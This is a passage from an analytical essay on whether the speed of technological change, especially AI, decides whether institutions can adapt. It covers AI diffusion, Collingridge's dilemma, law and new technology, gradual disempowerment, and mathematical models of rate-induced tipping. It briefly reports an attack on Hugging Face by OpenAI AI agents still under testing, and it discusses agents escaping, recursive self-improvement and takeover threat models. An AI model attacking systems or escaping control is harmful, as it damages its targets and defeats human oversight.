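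AI has probably spread furthest in software, but even there final output has grown much less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only about 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. We would expect this from the four stages, because even when AI writes code faster, someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. Some of the gap may also be temporary, since a product started this year may not come out until next year.

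These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that heavy, productive use lags well behind access. They cannot show that the lag will last for decades, because generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years.

### The boldest users

The critics' first objection is that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the rapid-progress scenario AI 2027, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, while its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The essay cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

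Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. The American Medical Association survey that found most doctors used AI counted the transcription of dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% suggests that the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. Neither figure measures how often the AI's answer changed a patient's treatment.

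The AI Futures Project is more convincing when it says that hours of use are a poor guide to influence. An official could set a country's tariffs after a single session with a chatbot. The session would take up a tiny share of working hours, but the tariffs could affect every importer in the country.

Competition might also force cautious organisations to hurry. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the assumptions behind the slow view, raises the possibility that nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries will adopt AI first and drive the others out of business. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where haste did not help. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, pulled ahead. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and was due to close.

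They concede that social media was an exception. TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, companies neglected safety, and regulators were slow to act. When a car hits someone, its maker is usually easy to identify, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do. Caution may therefore slow AI much more in transport and medicine than in areas where harm is hard to trace.

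### If AI fits itself in

A second objection challenges the comparison with electricity. Engineers had to redesign the factory around the motor, but *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt to an existing job. The AI Futures Project thinks this has begun, because a lawyer can consult a chatbot much as she would a paralegal. It also rejects the idea that learning from the real world must take decades. A teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so the slow progress of self-driving cars may only show that today's AI needs far more examples than a person does.

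Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside AI itself. Their *Guide* argues that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not causing delays, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the bottlenecks in place. Faster learning would not change who is legally responsible when an AI system makes a mistake.

A case from May 2026 offers evidence for both sides. Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined the claim with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay. They found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google did not say how many attempts it had taken to write. Specifying the work had evidently taken considerable effort. But they also accepted that there was growing evidence that agents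 can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

If such agents learn to do the integration themselves, products will take less time to build and adopt. Much of the remaining delay will then come from rules and from people's willingness to follow them. *Lab vs. Life* notes that the slow view is partly a bet that people will choose caution. Slow adoption is therefore not a safe reason for a government to relax its rules, because those rules may be part of what slows it.

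### Harm before anyone adopts

The *Guide* states that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. An attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 has since weakened that claim. The attack did not depend on any customer adopting the AI agents that carried it out, because OpenAI was still testing them, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*.

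Narayanan and Kapoor could count any test with a route to the internet as deployment. Deployment can then begin inside a laboratory, months before a product exists, and slow diffusion offers no protection at that stage. Their original essay accepts that an AI agent might escape from an obscure user and cause a catastrophe, but it treats this as a speculative risk and recommends the same defences as against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity. Those defences might well help, but they have to be ready before the accident.

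AI laboratories also adopt their own models faster than any other customer does. The AI Futures Project considers laboratories, governments and the military the most important users, and argues that little prevents a laboratory from using a new model immediately to build the next one. If this leads to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems make ever better versions of themselves, slow adoption by ordinary firms will not hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even a much better model would run into the same outside limits when people tried to use it. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, which they say involves classified abilities and needs separate study.

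### What would change their minds

In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's large effects, good and bad, to take decades. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. Even then, he does not think that any single laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

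The original essay also says that if people adopted AI very quickly for high-stakes work, regulators might not be able to step in until it was too late. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no such case by April 2025, and they named the rate of adoption as a key figure to watch. Their dispute with those who fear rapid change is thus partly about which speed to measure and how high it is. Narayanan and Kapoor add that slow regulation is already a problem and would remain one even if adoption never sped up.

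## The case that slow change can defeat institutions too

If AI takes decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions will have decades to respond. But more time will help little if a government learns of a harm only after people have come to depend on the technology that causes it, if a court's rules never anticipated that technology, or if the change gradually takes away people's power to correct it.

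### Too early or too late

Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) calls the problem of harms that come to light too late the *dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, people can change or abandon it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. *Entrenchment* is the process by which a widely used technology becomes costly or politically hard to change.

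Little is known about a new technology early on, partly because it has not yet settled into a fixed form. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and fit it into social and economic life.

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The lead stopped engines from knocking, so carmakers could build more powerful ones, and refineries came to rely on it. Doctors knew lead was a poison, and several warned against the fuel after refinery workers died in 1924. But they had little evidence about the effects of small doses over many years, and for about four decades the companies behind the additive paid for most of the research. Strong evidence that low levels of lead harm children's intelligence came only in the 1970s. By then engineers had been designing cars and refineries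 around leaded fuel for half a century, and the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

That change was slow, but this did not help much because the people paying for the research had little reason to look for harm.

The sedative thalidomide spread much faster. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and soon became one of the country's most popular sleeping pills. In November 1961, a doctor linked it to severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew it within two weeks. The harm was far easier to see than a small loss of intelligence, and patients could take another pill, whereas oil companies had to rebuild refineries. How entrenched a technology becomes therefore depends a good deal on the kind of technology. Jedlička (2026) similarly says in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *lock-in* often owes less to a technology's merits than to coordination, past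 investment and routine.

### When delay helps

In the United States, delay solved the dilemma. A company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe. She was still asking fourteen months later, when news came from Germany that it caused birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but the agency counted only 17 in the United States.

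The delay worked because the knowledge came from elsewhere. Doctors needed a certain number of cases to recognise the pattern. If every country had introduced the drug more slowly, those cases would have taken longer to appear, and the discovery would have come later.

Suppose a technology spreads to another 5% of all firms each year and becomes entrenched when half of them depend on it, which takes ten years. Suppose it also causes a disease that takes fifteen years to develop. The harm then comes to light five years after entrenchment, which is too late. If the technology spreads half as fast, entrenchment takes twenty years and the harm comes to light five years before it. Speed decides the outcome in this case, because the harm comes to light before entrenchment only if the technology spreads to less than about 3.3% of firms a year.

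Now suppose the harm appears only when three quarters of firms use the technology, perhaps because markets become unstable once most traders rely on the same software. If adoption grows by five percentage points a year, the technology becomes entrenched after ten years and the harm becomes known after fifteen. At half that speed, these take twenty and thirty years. Slowing adoption doesn't help, because at any speed the technology is entrenched before the harm is known.

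Delay therefore helps when people can learn about a technology's effects without wide use, through the slow course of a disease, laboratory research or another country's experience. If they can learn only from wide use, delay doesn't help, because it slows learning and entrenchment together.

Cases where knowledge develops independently of a technology's use support the ratio version of the speed-alone claim. The claim is much harder to defend when knowledge depends on use, because even a regulator that acted on the day of discovery would be too late. A defender could count discovery as part of the response, but then slowing the technology would slow the response by the same proportion. The ratio would never change, so a slower technology would make no difference.

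Collingridge recommended making decisions that could be reversed later, rather than slowing technology down or trying to forecast its effects better. In the example, a government might require firms to keep a working alternative, so that the technology became entrenched only when 80% of firms depended on it. A harm that appeared at 75% would then be discovered before the technology became entrenched, however fast it spread.

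*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the assumptions about time, knowledge and power behind the dilemma. The case of leaded petrol gives some reason to doubt the assumption about knowledge. People knew enough in the 1920s to be suspicious of the fuel, and better knowledge came late partly because of who controlled the research.

### Laws written for something else

A law can also fail before a technology has become entrenched. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, asks what goes wrong when an old rule is applied to a new technology, whereas writers on the pacing problem often describe a race between law and technology. Many technologies cause no trouble. An electric can opener requires no change in the law, and would require none even if every household bought one in the same week. Legal problems arise when a technology lets people do something new, and Bennett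 Moses sorts them into four types.

A new technology can create a *need for special laws*. Cars needed traffic rules, and some governments have required health insurers to cover in vitro fertilisation. Other governments may want to ban or restrict a new practice because it is dangerous or offends people's values.

Another is *uncertainty* about how existing law applies. A divorcing couple in Tennessee disagreed about what should happen to their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded them to the wife. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then decided that the embryos were neither persons nor property, and weighed the couple's interests instead. Nobody had to choose between these categories until doctors could keep an embryo outside the body, so earlier legislators had not been careless.

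A rule can also be *over-inclusive*, covering cases its purpose does not require, or *under-inclusive*, missing cases its purpose does require. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers from discrimination based on disability. As the Supreme Court had interpreted it by 2007, it probably did not protect a healthy worker whose genetic test showed a high risk of future disease. Congress passed a law against genetic discrimination in 2008, thirteen years after a member first introduced a bill on the subject.

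The last type is *obsolescence*, which occurs when technology removes the reason for a rule. An 1872 California law presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. He could not dispute this, which made some sense when courts had no good way to determine who the father was. Lawyers began to use blood tests as evidence of paternity in the 1930s, but the state did not let them overturn the presumption until 1980.

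Fast technology cannot explain that delay, because legislators had about half a century to react. They may have kept the rule on purpose, since it also protected marriages and children. If so, the obstacle was a disagreement about the law's purpose, which slower progress in blood testing would not have settled.

An invention can reverse the effect of a rule without anyone changing its wording. Some American states let farmers claim for damage by wandering cattle only if they had fenced their land. Legislators meant this to keep the range open for herds. Then barbed wire made it cheap to fence large areas, so the rule no longer kept the range open, and farmers got the protection from cattle that they had failed to win in the legislature.

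Better drafting solves only part of the problem. Someone who bans vehicles from a park can specify whether the ban covers bicycles, but cannot list machines that nobody has invented. Suppose a law requires every new car to have a particular kind of brake. Legislators can make it fairer to rival designs by requiring instead that every new car can stop within a certain distance. That rule would still be a poor fit for a future car that has weak brakes but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Bennett Moses therefore thinks a legal system also needs agencies, courts and law reform bodies that can revise its rules as technology develops.

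Her typology is strong evidence against the prediction version of the speed-alone claim, at least for law, because no one can predict from how fast a technology is spreading whether it will make a rule uncertain or obsolete. The typology only limits the ratio version, because each problem still takes time to solve. If new kinds of conduct appeared every month rather than every decade, courts could fall behind on disputes they would otherwise have settled one by one. But defenders of the claim would then have to measure how often technology creates legally new conduct, which depends partly on what the existing rules cover.

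### When law comes first

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks the law rarely needs to change for a new technology. General rules about fraud, injury, contracts and property apply to new machines much as they did to old ones, and judges can extend them case by case. He worries more that legislators will act early, out of fear, and pass laws specific to a technology, which can fix its design too soon and protect the largest firms. For example, when Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

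The dispute over the embryos partly supports him, since judges resolved it without a new statute. The case of genetic discrimination doesn't support him, because American employers were largely free to choose their workers unless a statute stopped them. His argument still complicates the dilemma of control, because a government that acts early to prevent entrenchment may entrench something else.

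Bennett Moses and Dickinson mainly discuss how law should respond to existing technologies. In *The Ethics of Invention* (2016), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, objects to the idea that law merely lags behind. She argues that law helps to make technologies, for instance by deciding who may own them and who must pay for the damage they do.

Patents on living things illustrate this. In 1980 the US Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that an inventor could patent a bacterium altered to break down crude oil. Investors then had more reason to fund biotechnology, because companies could expect to patent the organisms they made. The American patent office granted Harvard a patent on a cancer-prone mouse in 1988, but Canada's Supreme Court refused one in 2002, also by five votes to four. Both countries were considering the same mouse, so the speed of genetic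 engineering cannot explain why they reached different decisions.

Bennett Moses describes an older example that also fits Jasanoff's view. Judges in Illinois had to decide whether a railway line was a public road or private property, because the answer affected who paid when animals were injured on the track. In one case they treated it as a public road, so the company did not have to build a fence. In a later case they treated it as private property, and the railway won again. Rulings like these made railways cheaper to run.

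If Jasanoff is right, the speed of technological change depends partly on what institutions have already done, so it cannot be an outside force that decides whether they adapt. That counts against all three versions of the claim as an explanation of why institutions fail. The argument leaves open whether a legislature can still control an industry thirty years after helping to create it, when many voters work there and its owners can pay for lobbyists.

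### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their societies without a sudden jump in what AI can do, and without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The paper argues that it matters more, though it is less visible, that none of these systems can run without human work and cooperation.

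Firms pay people because they need labour, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. Pay for labour has been around 60% of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all mental work, workers may have no other tasks to move to. A firm that keeps people in charge could lose business to one that does not, and people may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to automate. As wages shrank, firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

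People might still live comfortably for a while on dividends or state payments but have little say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford even land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Culture has also depended on people to hold ideas and pass them on. An idea that badly damaged the communities that held it tended to disappear when those communities failed. If AI systems produce most stories, news and arguments, and increasingly exchange them with one another, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. People who rely on AI companions for affection and advice would also learn much of what they believe from those companions.

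A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the growth of public education and political rights. Depending on citizens also restrains rulers, since soldiers and police officers can refuse an order. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages, and uses AI for administration and policing, can do without much of this cooperation. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice and used them to draft and interpret laws.

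These changes could reinforce one another, and fixing one may worsen another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, that makes up for lost wages but leaves citizens dependent for money on a state that no longer depends on them.

The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, argues that such states lose the incentive to look after their people. It overstates this by claiming that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government, which looks more like relative disempowerment. Norway is a counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably in part because its institutions were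 already strong.

The regulator from the earlier example, which faced a steady gap of twenty units, could fail in this way. Suppose technology keeps adding two units to the gap every year, but the share of the gap that the regulator closes each year falls steadily from a tenth to nothing over fifty years. After ten years the gap is still below 22, a change hardly anyone would notice. After fifty years it is about 58, and from then on it grows by two units every year because the regulator no longer closes any of it.

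*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way slow change can defeat institutions. Each time institutions leave a decision to AI, people lose some of their ability to make such decisions. Eventually people still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to challenge AI's decisions.

A defender of the ratio version can correctly reply that the ratio rose in the example because the regulator's response slowed down, but the speed of technology did not cause that slowdown. If institutions weaken according to how much work people have handed over, rather than how quickly, then the size of the change would decide the outcome and slower progress would only postpone it.

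No country has yet gone through such a transition, so gradual disempowerment is only a possible counterexample to the claim that speed alone decides whether institutions can adapt. Kulveit and colleagues also think speed matters. They expect that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, and they fear that culture could change too fast for people to learn to resist harmful ideas.

### Would people notice in time?

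One reply is that gradual change leaves time to notice a problem and correct it. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson contrasts gradual disempowerment with a coup or an AI takeover, where people may see the danger only when it is too late to act. He expects people to understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and to have capable AI to help them respond. If everyone stood to lose everything, they would also have a strong reason to stop it. He therefore thinks most work on the problem can wait.

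Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who own AI and other capital. Governments could tax any income that AI systems kept for themselves. He guesses that, if developers can make AI do what people want, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either a few people gaining extreme power or a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals.

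That reply hardly rebuts the argument for most institutions. A legislature that serves only a few hundred owners of AI companies has stopped doing its job, even though people still hold the power. But the reply suggests that the outcome may depend more on who owns AI than on how fast it arrives.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may keep their votes, but doubt that those votes will still matter much. Formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it. But kings noticed that they were losing power. One fought a civil war against Parliament, and another fled abroad when his opponents brought in an army.

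Jedlička thinks that Kulveit and colleagues leave out this kind of conflict. The feedbacks in their account all make matters worse. In the past, people have organised against new machines. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines from 1830, though with little lasting success. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. The European Union's social protections might also help it absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere. Jedlička therefore considers a smooth worldwide decline unlikely. He adds that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off an abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*.

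People would probably notice something, but that helps only while they can still act. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. The studios gave way partly because they still needed writers. If AI could write the scripts, the same strike would put little pressure on them. A slow transition gives people more years to respond, but the early years are more useful, so waiting for clearer evidence, as Davidson suggests, could be a mistake.

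Kulveit and colleagues also warn that countries which limit AI to protect human influence may fall behind those that do not, leaving the most powerful economies in states where people have the least say. They want governments to coordinate and to track measures like AI's share of national output and of major corporate decisions. *Position* applies the same reasoning to its proposed tax, arguing that legislators should pass it before governments lose their incentive to serve citizens who no longer fund them.

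## Mathematical models of a critical speed

Some institutions may fail even when change is slow. In simple mathematical models, fast change can also make an institution fail when it would have survived the same change at a slower pace. Mathematicians can often calculate the critical rate at which failure begins.

### Falling too far behind

The regulator from the earlier example, which closes a tenth of the gap each year, can function with a steady gap of 20 units. Suppose that firms stop obeying it once the gap reaches 50. If technology adds six units a year instead of two, the gap grows towards 60, and the regulator fails when it reaches 50. Its critical rate is five units a year. The regulator would catch up with any level of technology, however advanced, if technology paused before the gap reached 50.

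Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this *rate-induced tipping*. In their study of the climate, they distinguish this type of tipping from two other ways a system can leave its normal state. In *bifurcation-induced tipping*, conditions cross a level at which the normal state no longer exists, so the system leaves it however slowly conditions changed. In *noise-induced tipping*, a random shock knocks the system out of its normal state. In rate-induced tipping, the system has a stable state at every fixed level of conditions, but that state moves as conditions change, and the system falls too far behind it.

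In their simplest model, the system moves towards its stable state at a speed proportional to the distance between them, and it tips if that distance exceeds a *tipping radius*. When conditions change steadily, the critical rate is the recovery speed multiplied by the tipping radius. For the regulator, that is 0.1 × 50, or five units a year. If firms kept obeying the regulator until the gap reached 100 units, the critical rate would double, just as it would if the regulator worked twice as fast.

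The boundary between safe and unsafe speeds can be sharp. In a simple model of the Earth's temperature, Ashwin and colleagues changed how the planet reflects sunlight, always between the same two settings but at different speeds. A warm stable state existed throughout. The temperature strayed from that state and returned when the speed of the change was 0.18 per year, but never returned when it was 0.19.

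Speed can also prevent tipping. If conditions pass through a dangerous range, a system may survive a quick passage but not a slow one, much as a finger can pass quickly through a candle flame without a burn.

### A system that chases its conditions

The regulator copes up to a fixed threshold and fails beyond it. Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, use a richer model in which a poor fit does damage over time. They intend it to apply to coral reefs, cities and governments.

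Picture an examination board whose pupils have begun to use chatbots for their coursework. *E* stands for conditions, here the amount of coursework a chatbot can do. *ε* is the value of *E* that would suit the board's present rules best. *x* is the board's health, for instance how far universities and employers trust its grades. Two equations describe how the board responds:

d*ε*/d*t* = *α*(*E* − *ε*)

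d*x*/d*t* = −*x*² + 1 − (*E* − *ε*)²

In the first equation, the board revises its rules in proportion to the gap between current conditions and the conditions the rules suit, with the constant *α* as its response speed. In the second, the gap reduces the board's health by an amount equal to the gap squared, so a gap of 2 does four times as much damage as a gap of 1. When there is no gap, health settles at 1. If a scandal pushes it down to −0.5, it recovers. Below −1 the board collapses, meaning its health keeps falling even if the rules fit perfectly, perhaps because each university that abandons the grades gives the next one a reason to do the same.

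Conditions start at zero, rise at a steady rate *r* until they reach *E*_max, and then stay there. The size of the gap, or lag, follows from the first equation in three steps.

1. Write *L* for the lag *E* − *ε*. While conditions are rising, d*L*/d*t* = *r* − *αL*. This is the same rule that governed the regulator's gap.
2. If the board starts with a perfect fit, the solution is *L* = (*r*/*α*)(1 − e^(−*αt*)). The lag climbs towards *r*/*α*.
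3. The rise lasts for a time *E*_max/*r*. The largest lag is therefore (*r*/*α*)(1 − e^(−*αE*_max/*r*)), after which the lag shrinks towards zero.

A board that starts at *x* = 1 cannot collapse unless the lag exceeds 1. While the lag is below 1, the drain is less than the +1 in the second equation, so health cannot fall below zero. But a lag above 1 does not guarantee collapse, because the lag may fade before health reaches −1.

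Finding out what happens requires numerical integration, which means following the equations forward in small steps. The table gives the results for a board that starts at *x* = 1.

| Response speed *α* | Total change *E*_max | Rate *r* | Largest lag | Lowest health | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.66 | stays healthy |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.55 | −0.30 | dips and recovers |
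| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.26 | falls past −1 | collapses |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1.39 | about 0.5 | dips and recovers |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 2.26 | about 0.2 | dips and recovers |
| 1 | 0.9 | any | below 0.9 | above 0.43 | never collapses |

The first three boards are identical and face the same total change, so only the speed can explain why the third one collapses. It falls past −1 shortly after conditions stop changing, so a pause at that moment would come too late. The critical rate for a board like these lies between 2.5 and 3. The lag already exceeds 1 at a rate of about 1.06, so the board suffers badly but still recovers across a wide range of speeds.

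The fourth board faces the change that destroyed the third, but it responds three times as fast and loses only about half its health.

For the fifth board, both the change and the response are three times as fast as for the third, so the ratio between them and the largest lag are the same. The fifth board nevertheless recovers, because trust declines at the same rate as before but the lag lasts only a third as long, so it does less damage.

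A total change of 0.9 creates a lag of at most 0.9, even if it happens instantly. That is too small to destroy a healthy board, including one that never revises its rules. A board with *α* = 1 can survive any change smaller than 2, however fast it comes, because the lag shrinks before it has reduced the board's health enough to destroy it.

The outcome also depends on the board's initial health. At a rate of 2.5, with *α* = 1 and a total change of 3, a board that starts at full health falls to about −0.75 and then recovers, while one that starts at zero, perhaps after an earlier scandal, collapses.

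In the model, *α* stays the same however badly the board is doing. A real board that lost its fees and its best examiners would probably revise its rules more slowly, which would make collapse easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention this feedback but leave it out of the model.

### When neighbours supply the capacity

Few institutions adapt alone. A small country's drug regulator may rely on assessments by larger agencies, and an examination board learns from schools and universities. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore link many copies of their system in a network, where each copy's response speed depends on the health of its neighbours. A neighbour in full health contributes fully, one at *x* = 0 contributes half as much, and one at *x* = −1 contributes nothing.

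Suppose systems have four neighbours on average, and four healthy neighbours give a system a response speed of 1. A system with only two neighbours then has a speed of 0.5. If conditions rise at a rate of 0.7, its lag climbs towards 1.4, and it collapses if the rise lasts long enough. Its neighbours then respond more slowly, and some of them collapse next. In the simulations, poorly connected systems usually collapsed first, and well-connected ones collapsed later because they had lost the systems that supported them.

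Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated 30 networks of 1,000 systems each. Above a critical rate of change, every system collapsed. In a narrow range just below it, which included a rate of 0.475, some networks survived and others did not. A single system with a response speed of 1 can follow any rate below 1 indefinitely, so relying on neighbours roughly halved the fastest rate the systems could follow.

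This result depends on what the links carry, which in the simulations is only help. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that links can also carry shocks, as when one bank's failure brings down its lenders, in which case the best-connected systems might collapse first.

Systems are rarely in perfect health when a change begins, so Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*, studied how the risk of collapse depends on the speed of change across many starting states. They simulated ten real networks of plants and their pollinating insects. For each network, they picked 100,000 starting states from which all the species would have survived under fixed conditions. Then they raised the insects' death rate at various speeds and counted how often the network collapsed.

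The share of starting states that collapsed closely followed the formula *B* × e^(−*C*Δ/*r*), where Δ is the total rise in the death rate, *r* is the speed of the rise, and *B* and *C* are constants that differ from one network to another. For a network in the Azores, *B* is 0.39, *C* is 0.12 and Δ is 0.14. When the death rate rises at a speed of 0.168, about 35% of the starting states collapse. At a tenth of that speed, 14% collapse, and at a hundredth, about 0.002% do.

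Panahi and colleagues conclude that slowing a harmful change may not be enough unless its speed falls almost to zero. But under their formula, the first tenfold reduction in speed removes more than half of the risk in the Azores network, and the second removes nearly all the rest. They are right that a modest slowdown may achieve little if the change is already very fast. For example, halving the speed from 0.168 lowers the risk only from 35% to 32%.

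### Voters and delayed governments

Old information can make an institution unstable even when it responds quickly. The same thing happens in a shower with a long pipe. The water is cold, so you turn up the heat, and nothing happens. You turn it up further, and a few seconds later the water scalds you.

Gros (2017) applies this idea to democracies in *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics*. In his model, *D* describes how much say people have in government, and *V* describes how much say they want. He scales both so that they balance at 1.

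*T*_D × d*D*/d*t* = *V*(*t* − *T*) − *D*(*t*)

*T*_V × d*V*/d*t* = *σ*(*D*(*t*)) − *V*(*t*), where *σ*(*D*) = 2/(1 + e^(*β*(*D* − 1)))

The first equation describes a government that moves towards what voters wanted *T* years ago, for instance at the last election. *T*_D is the time the government needs to adjust its policies to match. The second equation describes voters whose values shift over a period *T*_V. The more say they have, the less they want to add. *β* measures how sharply they react to an imbalance.

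Gros sets both the delay and the government's adjustment time at 4 years, and *T*_V at 15 years. When *β* is below about 11.4, the system returns to balance after a shock, though near the threshold this can take decades. Above the threshold, it never settles, because the government keeps correcting for complaints voters no longer have, and by the time it finishes, they want the opposite. At *β* = 20, one full swing takes about 24.5 years.

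Shortening the delay helps much more than speeding up the government's adjustment. Under the conditions Gros derives, the threshold would be about 13 if the government adjusted instantly but still acted on what voters wanted four years earlier. It would be about 40 if the government took the usual four years to adjust but acted on what voters wanted only one year earlier. With no delay, the system is stable however sharply voters react and however slowly the government adjusts. A legislature that wanted to keep up with fast-changing opinion would therefore do better to consult voters more often than to pass laws more quickly.

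Governments act on both recent and old wishes, from last month's polls to promises from a decade ago. Gros finds that spreading out the delay makes the system more stable. The threshold is 11.4 with a fixed delay of four years. It rises to 13.7 when delays are spread evenly between zero and eight years, and to 24.1 when recent wishes count most and older ones fade gradually, with the average still at four years.

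Gros's best-known figure comes from the last case. In the model, voters' reaction time is 2*T*_V/*β*, or 30 years divided by *β*. At a threshold of 24.1, the reaction time is about 15 months. If the average delay is one year, the threshold is 50.7 and the reaction time is about 7 months. Gros therefore estimates that democracies may become unstable once voters' political values respond within 7 to 15 months. The estimate depends heavily on how the delays are spread, since a single four-year delay, with a threshold of 11.4, would give a reaction time of about 32 months.

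Nobody has measured *β* for a real electorate, and Gros accepts that confirming or rejecting his approach would take far more data. He notes that Australian surveys have shown swings in values of roughly the length and size the model predicts. But the survey record is only long enough for one or two swings of about twenty years, so the match could be a coincidence.

Some evidence that people now react faster comes from music. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (Schneider and Gros, 2019) shows that American number-one albums of the mid-1970s took about seven weeks to reach the top, whereas nearly all those of 2014 to 2018 entered the chart there. Part of the change may come from how the chart was compiled, since Billboard stopped phoning record shops for their sales in 1991 and moved to a new data source. The German and Dutch charts show a similar trend, which makes a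 real acceleration more likely. But buying an album is a quick decision that requires no lasting commitment, whereas political loyalties can last a lifetime. Schneider and Gros only suggest that politics may have accelerated too, and they note that attempts to measure such long-term changes are rare.

### Bacteria that ran out of steps

The best experimental evidence for a critical speed comes from bacteria. In *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013) grew populations of *E. coli* in rising doses of the antibiotic rifampicin and varied how quickly the dose rose. Gallie wrote on the BEACON Center website that microbes suit such experiments because their generations last minutes or hours and their populations number in the billions.

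Populations survive such a change only if a protective mutation appears and spreads in time. Biologists call this *evolutionary rescue*. They already knew that it is more likely when change is gradual in part because more of the population stays alive and can produce a useful mutation.

Lindsey and colleagues found a second reason. Some mutations prepared the bacteria for further mutations, and the combination let them survive a high dose. Bacteria with the first mutation could live long enough to gain the second if the dose rose gradually, but not if it rose abruptly. After an abrupt rise, only bacteria with a mutation that was protective by itself could survive. According to the University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013), the researchers concluded that rapid change "closes off paths that are accessible under gradual change".

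In the experiment, faster change removed some of the possible adjustments altogether. In the models of Vasconcelos and Gros, it leaves the system further behind, but the system can still make the same adjustments. Institutions may lose options as in the experiment when a reform has to come in stages. Britain's driving test, for instance, built on an existing licensing system. A government that needed a working test within a year of the first cars would have had to build everything at once.

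Other work on evolutionary rescue shows that survival depends on more than speed. Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, exposed hundreds of populations of another bacterium to different doses of an antibiotic. A population's initial size and genetic variation influenced whether it survived. The review *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* describes a similar result from theory, in which rescue from abrupt change depends on how severe the stress is and, crucially, on how much useful genetic variation the population already has.

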